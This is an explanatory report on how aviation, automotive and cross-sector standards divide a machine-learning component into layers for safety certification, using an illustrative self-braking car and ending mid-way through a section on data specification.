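# Layers of an AI component in safety certification: data specification, auxiliary models and system integration

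## What an AI component is and why ordinary software certification does not cover it

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard definition of certification, in which an independent party confirms in writing that a product meets stated requirements. Safety certification therefore needs a specification to check the product against, and machine learning makes that specification hard to find.

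In machine learning, an algorithm derives a function, called a model, from examples instead of a programmer writing it as rules. An AI component is the bounded part of a system that contains one or more of these learned models and the data processing they need. Ordinary software certification depends on tracing each requirement to the code that a person wrote to meet it, and a learned model has no such code. Standards bodies have responded by splitting the component into parts and assuring each part by its own method.

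### The running example

One example of a system with an AI component is a car that brakes by itself when a pedestrian is in its path. The car and all its numbers are illustrative. A camera photographs the road many times a second, and image preparation software crops and rescales each picture. A neural network, called the pedestrian detector, then takes the prepared picture and outputs a box around each person in it. The network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions, and training sets its constants, called weights.

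Two further parts check the detector. An anomaly detector flags pictures unlike those the developers intended the detector to handle, and an uncertainty module estimates how likely each box is to be wrong. Braking logic, which is ordinary hand-written code, uses the boxes, flags and estimates to decide whether to brake. The software runs on an on-board computer, which commands the brakes.

In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies committee expects a learned vision system to have at least an object detector, a novelty detector and a detector that flags when the system leaves its intended operating conditions. The committee also wants every learned component to quantify its own uncertainty.

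### Requirements go down, evidence comes back up

Aviation is the easiest place to learn how certification works, because each step has its own document. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment of the whole aircraft, in which they list every function and work out what would happen if it were lost or malfunctioned. They then sort these effects by severity. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, defines five severity classes and gives each an allowed probability.

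| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
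| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur over the working life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. For example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 50,000 hours each accumulates 5 × 10⁷ hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, one particular catastrophic condition would be expected to occur 0.05 times over the life of the fleet. The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability.

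Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards and assign them first to systems, each organised around a function such as electrical power. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), from the engineering standards body SAE, covers both validation (are these the right requirements?) and verification (does the design meet them?) at this level. The system's designers then allocate requirements to items, which are individual pieces of software or hardware. Software teams follow the standard DO-178C, and electronic hardware teams follow DO-254. Engineers gather evidence in the opposite direction, starting with the items. Tests on each item show that it meets its requirements, tests on the assembled system show that the items work together, and a final safety assessment checks the result against the original hazards.

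The FAA's distinction between failures and errors helps explain the fourth column of the table. After a failure, a part no longer functions as intended, whereas an error is a mistake someone made, for instance in the requirements, design or implementation. Engineers can estimate how often wires and pumps fail, but a design error is present in every copy from the first day. Engineers traditionally caught errors by testing a system exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that for complex functions this may be impossible or take an impractical number of tests.

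The substitute is development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives confidence that people have found and corrected their errors. Its rigour depends on what a malfunction could do to the aircraft. The glossary of The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, describes development assurance levels (DALs) from DAL A, for functions whose malfunction could be catastrophic, to DAL E, for those whose malfunction would not affect safety. So confidence in flight software depends much more on how people specified, wrote and checked it than on a measured failure rate.

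ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, follows the same pattern. Engineers analyse the hazards that malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts could cause, rate the risk, and pass requirements down to hardware and software. The ratings run from A to D, with D the strictest, which is the reverse of aviation's lettering.

In the running example, one hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. A system requirement might be that a car travelling at 50 km/h must stop before it reaches a person standing in its lane 40 metres ahead. Engineers use this requirement to derive a minimum deceleration for the brakes, a maximum delay for the computer, and a rule for the braking logic that a programmer can write in one line of code: brake fully if a box lies in the car's path, the time to collision is under 1.5 seconds, and the driver is not already braking.

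### Where learning breaks the chain

That line of code is traceable. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one. They also look for code that the tests written from the requirements never reach, which means either that a requirement is missing or that the code does something nobody asked for.

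Testers measure this with structural coverage. The strictest form in DO-178C is modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. The braking rule has three conditions, so four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions hold and the car brakes. In each of the other three, a different condition is false and the car does not brake.

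For the pedestrian detector, this chain fails one step below the top. Engineers can require that the detector find people up to 40 metres away, and they can state how often it may miss one. But they can't refine "find people" into statements precise enough to program, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels amount to a person. The National Academies committee raises the same difficulty about cars, saying it is unclear how one would specify that a picture contains one.

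Developers therefore skip the step and instead collect pictures, have people draw boxes on them, and run an algorithm that adjusts the network's weights until its boxes match the human ones. Tambon and colleagues describe this as a change from deduction to induction, so the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) traces the consequences through the aviation chain. The intended behaviour is learned in training rather than specified in "shall" statements. People cannot interpret the individual weights, so they cannot link a given weight to a given requirement. Structural coverage no longer distinguishes good test sets from bad ones, because every input exercises the whole network to some degree and a single test case can reach 100 per cent. Four well-chosen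 tests reveal a great deal about the braking rule, but one photograph of an empty road could give full coverage of the detector and reveal almost nothing about whether it finds people.

DO-178C still works for the code that carries out the network's arithmetic. It can show that the computer multiplies and adds correctly, but not that the weights are the right ones. Aviation authorities are starting with frozen models, which no longer learn once they are in service. As The Air Current points out, a frozen model can be fully deterministic on suitable hardware, so randomness is not the difficulty. A deterministic detector can still give the same wrong answer to the same picture every time.

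Data takes the place of the written specification. In the words of the National Academies committee, "the correct functioning of an ML component is specified by its data." Since no one can collect every possible input, that specification always has gaps. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input lying between training examples should get a response lying between theirs. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave this way.

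The data can also specify rules that nobody intended. The committee describes a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. No engineer wrote a requirement that snow indicates a bear, so a review of the requirements would not have found the problem.

One case suggests that the old process can cover more than this implies. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins Aerospace (Cofer's employer) agreed on a means of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The evidence included a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data, and test results. But the function is only advisory and is rated DAL D. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can presumably check its output against a correct answer for any input. For a pedestrian detector,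 they have only the labels that people drew.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) that current development assurance is not adapted to the shift "from programming to learning". Manufacturers had already proposed building neural networks into aircraft systems, and EASA had responded with a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which requires applicants to meet the objectives in guidance it had already published.

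According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned part contains no item at level A or B. That excludes the functions where an undetected error would do the most harm. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to respond to public comments on its first proposed AI regulations, published in November 2025.

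### Faults and insufficiencies

Suppose the car fails to brake because water has got into the camera's connector. This is a fault, because something broke. Now suppose the detector does not detect a man crossing the road with a large sheet of cardboard, even though the camera and memory are intact and the computer executes the trained weights exactly. Replacing every part with an identical new one would not change the result. This is an insufficiency, which means the component works as built, but not well enough.

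In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. Tambon and colleagues credit SOTIF with recognizing that an algorithm can work as its developers trained it to but not as they intended, which matters for machine learning. In 2021 they also found that it offered no strict criteria for weaknesses specific to learned models, such as poor handling of inputs unlike the training data.

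The aviation vocabulary does not fit insufficiencies well. The detector did not fail in the FAA's sense, because it had never been able to handle the man with the cardboard. The miss looks more like a development error, yet nobody can find a mistaken line of code. EASA therefore extends development assurance into what it calls learning assurance, which aims to find and correct errors in the learning process.

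The standard remedies for faults do little for insufficiencies. Aircraft designers guard against a broken part with a backup. In the car, a second computer with the same weights would protect against a processor failure but not against the cardboard, because both copies would miss the man. Insufficiencies are also to be expected. The National Academies committee concludes that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and that designers have to plan for this.

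### Stating the conditions and making the argument

Whether a system or component works well enough depends on where and when it is used. Its makers therefore state the conditions in which they intend it to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). For the car, these might be paved town roads, speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, daylight or street lighting, and no heavy snow. Missing a pedestrian on a lit street then counts against the detector, while missing one in a blizzard raises the question of why the system was still relying on the detector. The car has to recognise that it has left its ODD, and the committee warns that if it uses a learned component to do so, that component will make errors too. Even inside the ODD, a car on a public road can always meet an object that no training picture contained.

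A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case in which developers support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. For the braking rule, the argument needs only the requirement, the line of code and the four tests. For the detector, the developer might offer a low miss rate on a large set of test pictures. That supports the claim only if the pictures resemble the roads where people will drive the car, and the developer needs separate evidence that they do.

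Developers can build this argument one layer at a time:

- Data specification: the requirements on what the training and test data must contain, how people label them and how developers check their quality.
- Central model: the learned model that produces the output the system acts on, here the pedestrian detector.
- Auxiliary models: further models that check the central model's input, internal state or output, here the anomaly detector and, where it is itself a model, the uncertainty module.
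- Embedding: the software, hardware and procedures around the AI component that process its output or limit its effect, here the braking logic, the computer and the brakes.

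## How the standards divide the component into layers

A car maker might buy the pedestrian detector from one company and the on-board computer from another, and write the braking logic itself. Each company needs to know what evidence it must provide. Safety standards settle this by defining a component boundary, which separates what developers assure as the AI component from what they leave to system-level safety work. Aviation, the car industry and the cross-sector standards bodies place this boundary differently, and they use some of the same words for different things.

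### Aviation: a level between system and item

Aviation's existing standards cover systems and items, but not behaviour that comes from data. SAE and EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap. Its draft standard is ED-324 in EUROCAE's numbering and ARP6983 in SAE's.

In August 2025 the committee presented the seventh draft to the FAA. The slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), define an ML constituent as a bounded set of one or more learned models and the data processing needed to run them. The constituent may be hardware, software or both, and is "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". Developers follow a separate machine learning process for the constituent and conventional system development for the system around it.

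EASA's terms nest in much the same way. An AI-based system contains an AI/ML constituent, which contains a model. In the braking car, the AI-based system would include everything from the camera to the brakes. The constituent would contain the image preparation and the learned parts, and the model would be the pedestrian detector alone.

An ML constituent can be a container of items, one of which implements the model while the others are traditional software or hardware. For example, image preparation could be one software item, the detector another, and the chip that runs the detector a hardware item. The constituent can instead be part of a single item, such as a program that holds both the detector's weights and a lot of ordinary code. Engineers can then assure the ordinary code as they always have, but they need to show where in the program the learned part begins and ends.

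System engineers still carry out the functional hazard assessment, and they set requirements on the constituent's performance, the quality of its data and the development process. The number of the draft's objectives that developers have to meet depends on how severe a failure would be. According to the slides, a deployed model is simply software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The committee also equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds, so a detector that will always miss somebody can still be correct. If the system engineers allow it to miss 3 people in 100 and it misses 2, it counts as correct (the numbers are illustrative). The surrounding system has to deal with the people it misses.

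The first issue will cover only a narrow range of machine learning. The model must learn through supervised training, from examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs on which people have drawn boxes. It must also be non-adaptive, or frozen. The highest assurance level allowed is C, with equivalent limits for air traffic equipment. The draft leaves out cybersecurity and human factors.

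Under aviation rules, the level C limit would probably exclude a car's pedestrian detector, because failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal and a failure that severe usually calls for at least level B. However, the limit applies to the level of the item, and aviation practice sometimes lets designers give an item a lower level than the function it serves if an independent item backs it up. A learned detector could then contribute to a more critical function, as long as the safety argument relied mostly on something else.

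EASA also sorts applications by the role they leave to people. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels:

- Level 0: the AI gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
- Level 1: it assists a person who decides.
- Level 2: it decides or acts under human oversight.
- Level 3: it operates with little or no human intervention.

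These levels apply to the system, not its layers. The same pedestrian detector would be at Level 1 in a car that only sounds a chime and Level 2 or 3 in a car that brakes by itself.

ED-324 is late. An older version of its EUROCAE project page gave the end of 2025 as the target, and the August 2025 slides gave June 2026. SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, which the committee was still working through. In October 2026 the project page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the document as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish the use cases and supporting information in June 2027, so applicants may have the standard for months before they have worked examples.

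EASA's texts are also unfinished. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, contains objectives that applicants can use but EASA does not regard as definitive guidance. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper in its current plan. It says the paper extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (where a model learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic).

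EASA is developing the formal rules separately. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that the consultation would close in February 2026, and in September 2026 EASA had yet to answer the comments. A second proposal would build the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, expected it in 2026.

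### Cars: an AI system inside an encompassing system

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) for the car industry in December 2024 and already lists it for revision. It covers series-production road vehicles except mopeds.

ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the industry's split between faults and insufficiencies. For faults, developers adapt the parts of ISO 26262 on system development, software and supporting processes. For insufficiencies, they extend ISO 21448, which deals with functions that need a correct picture of the vehicle's surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers functions outside the scope of ISO 21448, and ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

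This document uses three vocabularies: those of ISO 26262 and ISO/IEC 22989 (the general dictionary of AI terms), and its own. One clause maps their layers onto each other. The word "item" will confuse readers from aviation, because in ISO 26262 it refers to the top of the hierarchy, the system or set of systems that carries out a function of the vehicle. Below the item come systems, then components, and finally software units and hardware parts. In the AI hierarchy, an AI system contains AI components, and one of these contains the trained model. ISO's "AI system" therefore corresponds to the whole AI component of the braking car, including the image preparation, while ISO's "AI component" is only one part of it.

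Software units, the lowest level of the hierarchy, are hard to identify in a neural network. Under ISO 26262, engineers test software unit by unit, and each unit has a task that someone can describe, but a layer of multiplications in the middle of a neural network has no such task. ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex on how to identify software units in systems built from neural networks.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies the scheme to a camera that reads traffic signs. The AI system has three functions. The first prepares the image by evening out the light, removing noise and resizing, and can reject images that are too dark or come from a damaged camera. The second draws a box around each object, and the third names the type of sign in each box. Everything else belongs to what Hawkins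 calls the encompassing system: the other sensors, the database that tracks objects over time, the software that decides what the car should do, and the steering and brakes.

Hawkins also shows how a requirement on the whole vehicle becomes a requirement on the learned part. Analysts first decide how many missed stop signs they can accept per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs a car meets over that distance gives an allowed probability of missing any one sign. The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, so the system architect works out how many of those frames need a correct detection. The architect also uses the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions to work out how far away it must detect the sign. The resulting requirement applies only to the learned part, which must find stop signs on the car's path, in the right place, in 95 per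 cent of the frames where one stands within 80 metres. A companion requirement appears to allow false detections in up to 1 per cent of frames.

Those numbers make sense only with the outer layers in place. At ten frames a second (an illustrative rate), false detections in 1 per cent of frames would mean one every ten seconds on average, so the decision software has to filter them. Missed signs are harder to handle. Suppose, again for illustration, that the car reacts if it detects the sign in at least one of three frames. If misses were independent from frame to frame, it would overlook a sign with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But a branch in front of the sign could cause misses in all three frames, raising the probability to as much as 1 in 20. The detector can meet the 95 per cent requirement in both cases, so the vehicle team has to find out which one describes real roads.

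Developers must also report back to the vehicle team any safety requirement that the AI system does not fully meet, or meets only in some conditions, such as daylight, so that the team can add protection elsewhere. The vehicle team is also responsible for the hazard and risk analysis, which is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe, likewise starts from requirements that the system's engineers have already allocated.

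ISO/PAS 8800 does not give figures like the 95 per cent. According to ISO, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so each project has to build its own safety argument. This makes the specification flexible, but two companies could both follow it and accept very different miss rates.

The specification does give developers a chain of cause and effect for tracing an insufficiency back to its root. UL, a safety certification company, illustrates this with training data that lacks one type of object, such as an animal, because the specification was inadequate. In the braking car, the chain for the man carrying a sheet of cardboard might have these links:

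1. Nobody required pictures of people carrying large objects, so the training data has none.
2. The detector does not learn to recognise such people.
3. A man with a sheet of cardboard crosses the road.
4. The detector outputs no box.
5. The braking logic receives an empty list, and the car does not brake.

The chain starts in the data, passes through the central model and ends in the encompassing system. Engineers can break it in several places, for example by adding pictures to the training data, having an anomaly detector flag the strange shape, or fitting a radar that detects any kind of obstacle. So the measure that prevents the accident can be in a different layer from the one where the mistake began.

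### Cross-sector: what the AI does and how well existing methods fit

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, starts from what the AI does in a safety-related system, because it is meant for every industry and the AI may not be part of a vehicle or an aircraft. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in January 2024 as a technical report, which gives developers information but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.

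TR 5469 offers an example of a classification with six usage levels. The cases from the car are illustrative.

- A1: the AI is part of the safety-related system, and the system can make automatic decisions with it. The pedestrian detector belongs here.
- A2: the AI is part of the safety-related system but cannot make such decisions. A learned diagnostic that checks the camera for dirt would be an example.
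- B1: developers use the AI only while building the system, but the function they build with it can make automatic decisions. They might have a learning tool propose the braking rule.
- B2: developers use the AI only while building the system, and no automatic decision results. It might suggest situations for them to test.
- C: the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly. A learned cruise control that keeps a longer distance would make emergency braking necessary less often.
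- D: the AI cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have isolated it. A voice assistant on a separate computer would qualify.

Levels B1 and B2 cover tools, which the other schemes treat differently. ISO/PAS 8800 covers uses that correspond to A1, A2 and C, but gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Under EASA's approach, a tool may need no qualification if people verify everything it produces, but it does if they rely on its output without verifying it. Suppose a learned tool draws some of the boxes on the training pictures for the pedestrian detector. A bad tool wastes people's time if they check every box, but its mistakes can affect the detector's weights if they check only a few.

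TR 5469 combines the usage levels with three technology classes, which describe how far existing methods apply. Developers can build and review Class I technology entirely with existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II, but developers can identify extra methods to cover the rest. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

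From level A1 to level C, Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs an additional set of requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. At level D, isolation protects the safety function regardless of class. This is also the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning in service.

A component usually contains technology of more than one class. TR 5469 gives the example of a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. Engineers can review the libraries under existing standards, which puts the libraries in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. The report likewise separates a model's form from its parameters, because existing methods suit the form but are much less useful for the parameters.

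The report also divides the AI system into three stages: developers acquire data, they derive knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and the system processes new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, list the topics that affect those properties, select methods to deal with the topics, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. For the car, a desired property could be that the detector works at dusk. One topic would be how dusk affects the camera, one method would be to test on pictures taken at dusk, and the criterion would be a maximum miss rate on those pictures. The developers then have to show that meeting all the criteria reduces the risk to a level that society already accepts for other technology.

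A component belongs in Class II rather than Class III if suitable extra methods exist, but TR 5469 does not specify how much evidence a method needs to count as suitable. Two assessors could therefore put the same pedestrian detector in different classes. The report calls its scheme an example, so assessors cannot rely on it to settle the disagreement.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor to TR 5469 that could be firmer. TS 22440 is a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They first planned a single document, but on 6 May 2024 they dropped that project and registered Part 1 of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* as a new one. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part lists subjects close to those of TR 5469, namely AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development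 tool. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series comes out, TR 5469 remains the cross-sector reference.

### Sorting by measure, and sorting by stage

The AI Assessment Catalog of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, first published in 2021, sorts the measures developers can take into four groups: data, AI component, embedding and operation. It is guidance, not a standard. For the braking car, adding more pictures taken at dusk would be a data measure, and retraining the detector would be a measure on the AI component. A rule that slows the car when the camera picture is poor would belong to embedding, and collecting reports of missed pedestrians from cars on the road would belong to operation.

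This arrangement suits an assessor who already knows the risk and wants to see what the developers did about it. If the detector misses people at dusk and all the developers' measures fall under data, the assessor can ask what protects a pedestrian when those measures fail. The ML constituent of ED-324 is more useful for dividing responsibility between teams.

Operation differs from the other three groups because it is a period of time, not a part of the product. A 2026 United Nations draft on AI in vehicles divides the whole subject by the risks that arise over the life cycle. Suppose a car maker switches to a new camera with slightly different colours two years after the first cars go on sale. In a division by parts, the change affects the data, the detector and the anomaly detector, and each team might reasonably assume that another one is dealing with it. In a division by stage, the change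 is one event with one set of risks, but somebody still has to assign the resulting work to the people who own each part, so both divisions are needed. ISO/PAS 8800 contains both, since it has clauses on operation and retraining as well as its layers.

### The braking car in each scheme

The table shows where the parts of the running example fall in each of the four layer schemes. The placements are an interpretation of the published definitions, and a team on a real project could justify different ones.

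| Part of the car | Draft ED-324 | ISO/PAS 8800 | TR 5469 | Fraunhofer catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test pictures | Data for developing the ML constituent | Datasets, with their own life cycle | Data acquisition and knowledge stages | Data |
| Image preparation | Data processing inside the constituent | Inside the AI system | Existing software standards | AI component |
| Pedestrian detector | Model inside the constituent | AI component inside the AI system | A1, Class II or III | AI component |
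| Learned anomaly detector | In the same constituent or in its own | Safety mechanism, inside or outside the AI system | Usually A2, sometimes C; Class II or III | AI component or embedding |
| Uncertainty module | Usually in the same constituent | Usually inside the AI system | A1 or A2, depending on how the braking logic uses it | AI component |
| Braking logic | Traditional software item | Encompassing system | Existing software standards | Embedding |
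| On-board computer | Hardware item, possibly inside the constituent | Execution platform, largely under ISO 26262 | Existing hardware standards | Embedding |
| Brakes | Another part of the system | Encompassing system | Existing standards | Embedding |

The schemes agree about the pedestrian detector and the brakes, but much less about the parts in between. For instance, an ML constituent may include hardware, so it can contain the on-board computer. Hawkins, however, leaves hardware failures out of his AI system example and assumes other work deals with them. A supplier that delivers a detector and a chip as one unit would therefore have to provide different evidence in the two industries.

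### An anomaly detector on either side of the boundary

The anomaly detector's place in the layers varies the most. Developers may include it in the ML constituent because the definition allows more than one model, but they do not have to, because the pedestrian detector can run without it. Their choice changes which party has to prove which claims.

Suppose one company builds both the pedestrian detector and the anomaly detector and puts them in the same constituent. The system engineers can then give that constituent a single requirement, such as a limit on the share of pedestrians that the detector misses without any warning. In an illustrative test, the company runs both models on the same 1,000 pictures, each with one pedestrian. The pedestrian detector misses 50 people, and the anomaly detector flags 30 of those 50 pictures. That leaves 20 pedestrians missed without a warning, or 2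 per cent of the total. The company can also adjust one model to compensate for the other, for instance by making the anomaly detector more sensitive when it can't improve the pedestrian detector any further.

Now suppose the car maker buys the two models from different companies. One supplier reports that its detector misses 50 people in 1,000 pictures, and the other reports that its anomaly detector flags 100 pictures in 1,000. The car maker cannot work out from these figures how many misses go unflagged. The number is 0 if every missed person is in a flagged picture, 50 if none is, and 45 if flags and misses are independent, because 90 per cent of pictures are unflagged. To find out, the car maker has to run both models on the same pictures, and it has to repeat the test whenever either supplier changes its model.

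One advantage of separate suppliers is that an outside supplier with its own data is more likely to notice what the first company overlooked, although this is not guaranteed. A company that trains both models on the same photographs may give them the same gaps. If the test pictures are also missing that type of situation, the 2 per cent figure will not reflect the gap.

An anomaly detector outside the ML constituent can be ordinary software, such as a rule that rejects any picture below a certain brightness. A programmer can trace such a rule to a requirement, and in aviation it would be a traditional software item under DO-178C, with no need for the new standard. A learned detector outside the constituent would be a separate ML constituent, so its developers would need requirements, data and test evidence for it as well.

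The first issue of the new standard, ED-324, covers only supervised learning, but some anomaly detectors learn what is normal from ordinary, unlabelled images. Such a detector seems to fall outside the standard whichever side of the component boundary it is on. An aircraft maker could then have an agreed way to assure the central model but none for the detector that monitors it.

In ISO/PAS 8800, the anomaly detector counts as AI used as a safety mechanism, and developers can apply the specification to it wherever it has to meet safety requirements. In the traffic sign example, even a simple check can involve both the AI system and the encompassing system. Image preparation inside the AI system rejects bad pictures, but in Hawkins the encompassing system brings the car to a safe state. The AI team must show that the check rejects the right pictures, while the vehicle team must show that the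 safe state is safe and that the car doesn't enter it so often that it endangers the traffic behind.

With the check in place, the AI team only has to prove that the sign detector works on the frames that pass it. This can make the detector's results look better than the driver's experience. If the check rejects one frame in five at dusk, the detector could find the sign in 95 per cent of the frames it receives while the car finds it in only 76 per cent of the frames the camera takes (again, the numbers are illustrative). The two teams have to agree whether a rejected frame counts as a miss, or they will interpret the 95 per cent differently.

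TR 5469 gives less weight to a model's location than to the consequences of its failure. A learned diagnostic normally falls under A2, but TR 5469 notes that the evaluation can change with how much safety depends on it. If the car's safety argument relies on the anomaly detector to catch missed pedestrians, A2 is the natural level. If a flag alone triggers braking, there is a case for A1, because the model then takes part in an automatic decision. If the car would be acceptably safe without the detector, which only reduces the risk further, C may be enough.

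Class III models, which nobody knows how to assure, have no accepted route at usage levels A1, A2 or C, so choosing a lower level among these does not help. Level D would avoid the problem, but it requires that the AI have no effect on the safety function, and an anomaly detector with no effect would be useless to the car.

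## Data specification: from operating conditions to dataset requirements

No matter where a standard draws the component boundary, an assessor has to judge the pedestrian detector's training images, because they take the place of a written specification. To do this, the assessor needs a statement of what the images should contain, which developers derive step by step from the car's operating conditions.

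### From the car's conditions to the detector's

EASA uses two terms for these conditions. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system, and the ODD covers only the AI component. The car industry usually applies "ODD" to the whole vehicle, so readers have to check which meaning a document uses. In EASA's terms, the braking car has an OD and its pedestrian detector has an ODD.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, treats the step from operating conditions to dataset requirements as ordinary systems engineering. Engineers can pass a share of the operating conditions down to each part, just as they do with requirements. The paper sorts the parameters into three groups: the environment (such as rain), the operation of the product (such as speed), and its health (such as whether it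 must still work with a failed sensor). The four authors come from Thales, Airbus, a consultancy and NASA's Ames Research Center, and their scheme feeds into the draft standard ED-324.

The pedestrian detector receives only pictures, so engineers have to work out how each condition in the car's OD changes them. For example, the detector must find people up to 40 metres away. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels (an illustrative figure), a person's height in pixels is 1,000 times their real height divided by their distance. A child one metre tall is then 25 pixels high at 40 metres, so the detector's ODD has to include people who appear that small. Engineers also add parameters that they would not list for the car as a whole, such as contrast and vibration blur.

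The ODD can be narrower than the OD. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned function for take-off, which must work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Developers have too little data from runways below sea level, so they restrict the model to sea level and above, and something else has to handle the lower altitudes. EASA allows the ODD to be wider than the OD in exceptional cases, if the additional range improves the model. The range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another. For instance, the detector's ODD might include light snow by day but not at night.

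### The DLR framework

EASA sets objectives for this derivation but does not prescribe a method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose one. They work at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, and their framework has five steps:

1. Write a concept of operations, which describes the users, their tasks and typical scenarios, including some in which the system is outside its intended conditions.
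2. Turn it into a table of the system's OD.
3. Break the system down into functions and mark those that a learned model will perform.
4. Derive an ODD for each AI component.
5. Use the ODD to help choose the model's inputs and architecture.

Each row of the OD table includes or excludes a condition and gives its range. The ODD table adds two columns, for how often the values occur and the sensor that measures them. The authors assume that any condition missing from the table does not affect the system, and require developers to validate that assumption.

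The use case is PYCASX, a research system modelled on ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. ACAS X looks up its advice in very large precalculated tables, and PYCASX compresses these tables with neural networks. One network gives vertical advice and another horizontal, so each needs its own ODD.

The vertical network illustrates how operating conditions change from the system to a component. The system's OD covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the network needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network's time horizon is at most 60 seconds, so the two can close by up to 10,000 feet in that time, which matches the range in the ODD. The ODD omits latitude and longitude because the geometry of an encounter is the same everywhere, but keeps flight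 rules because they affect how pilots behave.

Werner and colleagues compare their result with an ODD for a similar system from MLEAP, an EASA research project. The MLEAP ODD has six parameters, while Werner and colleagues' table for the horizontal network has 18 rows. One of the extra rows restricts the other aircraft to aeroplanes; without it, the data could include helicopters. However, MLEAP's networks only had to reproduce existing lookup tables, so the project could treat the input ranges as fully known.

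The longer table still has gaps. By Werner and colleagues' own checklist, the framework fully met 8 of the 11 requirements they took from EASA and partly met the other three. The distribution column has entries only where a parameter has a single fixed value, because they expect the rest to come from data that nobody has yet collected. They also assumed no GPS error and set the pilot's reaction time to zero, so training data made to this specification would contain no pilots who take a few seconds to respond. They did not build a dataset or train a model from their ODD, so the use case shows that engineers can carry out the derivation, but not that it leads to a safer model.

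### Requirements on the pictures

Developers next turn the ODD into a data specification. EASA expects the specification to cover, among other things, the data's origin, labelling, resolution and protection against corruption, as well as the independence of the datasets. Developers must also be able to trace every image to its source and reproduce each change they made to it.

There is no settled list of data quality properties. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) compares several lists and finds that even the terms differ. EASA, for example, treats completeness and representativeness as aspects of relevance and has no separate entry for balance. These working definitions keep the five apart:

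| Property | What it means | A test for the pedestrian pictures |
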